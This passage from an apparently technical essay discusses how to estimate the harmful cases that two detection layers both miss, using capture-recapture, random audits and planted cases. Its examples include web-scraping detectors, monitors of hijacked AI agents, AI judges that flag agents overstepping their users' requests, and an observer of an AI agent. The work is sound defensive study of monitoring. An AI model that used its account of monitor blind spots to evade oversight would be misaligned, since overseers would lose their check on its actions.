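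*Using Diverse Detectors for Detecting Malicious Web Scraping Activity* (Marques, Dabbabi and colleagues, 2018) first compared the tools on 1,469,744 unlabeled requests from March 2018. Both tools flagged 1,231,408 requests, CommTool alone flagged 43,648, Arcane alone flagged 9,305, and neither flagged 185,383. The tools agreed on 96.4% of requests, but Marques and colleagues couldn't tell whether the differences were useful. They wanted labels for the alarms and, "perhaps more importantly", for the requests that neither tool had flagged.

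Amadeus then labeled five days of traffic from May, which the same researchers analyzed in *Detecting Malicious Web Scraping Activity* (2018).

| Requests in May 2018 | Both flag | CommTool only | Arcane only | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scraping** | 1,369,281 | 146,998 | 1,430,200 | 1,878,532 | 4,825,011 |
| **Other** | 353 | 270 | 43,356 | 159,439 | 203,418 |

Of the 2.04 million requests that neither tool flagged, 92% were scraping. An operator who checked only the alarms and assumed that all other requests were harmless would have calculated the ratio of the two tools' TPRs correctly but gotten almost every other measure wrong.

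| Figure | Unflagged requests assumed harmless | With the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arcane's TPR divided by CommTool's | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Arcane's TPR | 95.0% | 58.0% |
| CommTool's TPR | 51.5% | 31.4% |
| Share of Arcane's misses that CommTool catches | 100% | 7.3% |
| Arcane's FPR | 2.1% | 21.5% |

The labels are hard to assess. Marques and colleagues call the labeling careful but don't explain how Amadeus recognized 1.9 million scraping requests that both of its tools had missed. The tools also affected each other's evidence. CommTool answered some visitors with a CAPTCHA at the start of a session, and when a bot failed it, Arcane had little activity to analyze. Such cases account for 34,896 of the 146,998 catches that only CommTool made.

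One large improvement could have been found from checked alarms alone. Every scraping request that only Arcane caught came from one of four *user agents*, the text strings browsers use to identify themselves. Ignoring Arcane's alarms on all other user agents would have cut its FPR from 21.5% to 0.2% without losing any of the scraping requests that the two tools caught between them. Marques and colleagues found and tested this rule on the same five days of traffic, so it might do less well on new traffic.

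### Estimating joint misses by capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. *Context Engineering* (2026) notes that software engineers have used the same calculation, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, to estimate how many defects in a program two independent reviewers both missed.

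For two layers, the calculation starts from the cases that the second layer caught. The first layer also caught a share a/(a + c) of them. If the layers' misses are independent, it caught the same share of the cases that the second layer missed, which is b/(b + d). Setting the two shares equal and solving for d gives

cases missed by both = (first only × second only) / both

The formula can be tested on several sets of harmful cases where the number missed by both layers is known. For the hijackings from the benchmark for Nous, it estimates 11 × 30 / 15, or 22, joint misses. For the harmful replies that two AI graders judged, it estimates 37 × 47 / 114, or about 15.

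| Harmful set | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's rule layer and Opus judge | 8 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Hijackings, gate and verifier | 22 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot replies, auditor and judge | 15 | 27 | 1.8 |
| Web scraping, CommTool and Arcane | 154,000 | 1,878,532 | 12 |
| Down syndrome, femur and humerus | 1.4 | 88 | 63 |

The estimate equals the true number of joint misses divided by the odds ratio between the layers. If the layers tend to catch different cases, as the gate and the verifier do, few cases fall in the "both" cell, and dividing by that small count makes the estimate too high. If they tend to catch the same cases, the "both" cell is large, the two "only" cells are small, and the estimate is too low. An underestimate is more dangerous for a defender, and a little dependence is enough to cause one. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin,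 2026) describes the two graders' errors as only weakly associated, yet the formula gives little more than half of their actual joint misses. The operator can't correct for the odds ratio, because calculating it requires the unknown number of joint misses.

Sorting the scraping requests by user agent and applying the formula to each group barely improves the estimate. One user agent, a version of Microsoft's Edge browser, accounts for 1.70 million of the 1.88 million joint misses. Separate estimates for the four user agents with joint misses add up to about 171,000, hardly more than the original 154,000, so most of the dependence lies within the groups.

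In the live trial of Nous, the formula gives zero joint misses however many calls both systems flagged, because the old system caught nothing that Nous missed. It would give zero for any pair in which one layer catches everything the other does, even if both layers were poor. The formula also needs confirmed catches. Applied to the raw March alarms, it gives an estimate of about 330 scraping requests among the 185,383 that neither tool flagged. The labeled traffic from May makes that estimate hard to believe.

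A third layer helps, but not enough to test whether the layers err independently. *The estimation of sensitivity and specificity in colorectal cancer screening methods* applied *latent class analysis* to three screening tests for people whose negative results had no follow-up. The method treats each person's true condition as hidden and estimates the error rates that best fit the pattern of results. Its usual form also assumes that the tests err independently among the ill and among the healthy. Three tests produce eight possible patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (three TPRs, three FPRs and the share of people who are ill), so no information is left to check the assumption.

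### Auditing a random sample of unflagged calls

An operator can estimate joint misses directly by having someone label a random sample of unflagged calls. Suppose there are 157 confirmed catches and 30,000 unflagged calls, roughly as in the trial of Nous. A reviewer labels 3,000 of the unflagged calls and finds 3 harmful ones. This gives an estimate of 30 joint misses and a combined TPR of 157/187, or 84%. The Wilson interval for 3 in 3,000 runs from about 10 to 88 joint misses, so the combined TPR could be between 64% and 94%.

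A reviewer who checks n calls and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that the true share of harmful calls is below about 3/n. After 300 clean calls the limit is 1%, which still allows 300 joint misses, almost twice the number of catches. To claim a combined TPR of at least 90%, the operator has to rule out 18 or more joint misses. That takes about 4,600 clean calls, or roughly 150 hours of review at two minutes per call.

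Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If a reviewer wrongly labels 1 in 200 harmless calls as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 harmless calls counted as misses, alongside the 3 real misses. A second reviewer can quickly recheck those 18, but won't see any harmful call that the first reviewer labeled harmless. Using a language model as the reviewer costs less, but the model also misses some harmful calls. In a blind comparison on 200 replies, one of Broadwater and Broadwater's automatic graders found 76% of the failures that a human found.

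The reviewer also shouldn't know which calls the layers flagged. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a small check of this kind on three AI judges that look for agents doing more than their users asked. For each judge, a human labeled ten runs: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had passed and three borderline ones. The human saw the conversation and the rubric but not the verdict. The human disagreed with one judge on 3 of 10 runs, and the paper attributes all three disagreements to the human misreading the rubric. Ten runs can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but, as the paper acknowledges, are too few to limit its error rate tightly. Even if a human confirmed all three passes, the Wilson interval would allow up to 56% of a judge's passes to be wrong.

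Auditors can find more misses per hour by looking where misses are likely. Broadwater and Broadwater tested this with 4,923 prompts that had produced no unsafe reply in five attempts. They tried each prompt another 150 times, and 790 produced at least one unsafe reply. A classifier trained only on the results of the first five attempts ranked the prompts by risk, and the top tenth contained 201 of the 790, about 2.5 times as many as a random tenth would. An operator might similarly audit unflagged calls that send data outside the company. Such an audit doesn't give the miss rate for the remaining traffic, so to estimate total misses, the operator must also sample the low-risk calls and weight each group by its size.

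### Planting known cases

An operator can plant harmful cases and count how many the layers flag, which avoids having to search for rare misses. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) used this method on language models that review documents. Each document contained four deliberate contradictions between sections, and another model with the answer key judged whether the review identified each one. Each reviewing model's miss rate was the share of its 160 planted contradictions that its reviews failed to identify.

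Planting needs far fewer cases than auditing. If the layers catch all of 59 independent planted cases, the operator can be 95% confident that their combined TPR on such cases is above 95%. To have the same confidence that it is above 99%, the operator needs 299 cases, all caught. The operator can also use the combined TPR to estimate how many harmful calls both layers missed in real traffic. If the layers catch 90% of planted cases and have 157 confirmed real catches, there were probably about 174 harmful calls, of which both layers missed about 17.

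The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. In Nous, the verifier caught 88% of the developers' own hijackings that the gate missed, but none of the missed attacks from AgentDojo. If real attacks are harder to catch than the planted ones, the operator will underestimate the joint misses. A close resemblance is difficult to achieve because a planted attack must do no damage if it succeeds. For example, a planted payment has to go to an account that the operator controls, and a layer that checks payments against a list of approved accounts may treat that account differently from a thief's.

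Planted cases also help interpret a period without alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an observer that watches a working AI agent for failures that look like normal output. Its developers sabotaged the agent's output in six ways, and the observer caught all six without a false alarm on four clean cases. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised a false alarm about a star-rating field shared by roughly ten sources, and the developers fixed the problem the same day. The observer then ran for 26 days without an alarm. Either the agent produced no such failures or the observer missed them. The sabotage tests don't rule out misses, because six catches out of six are compatible with a true TPR as low as 61%. The tests were also run offline, so they couldn't show that the observer was still working in the live system. A few planted failures during the 26 days would have tested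 that.
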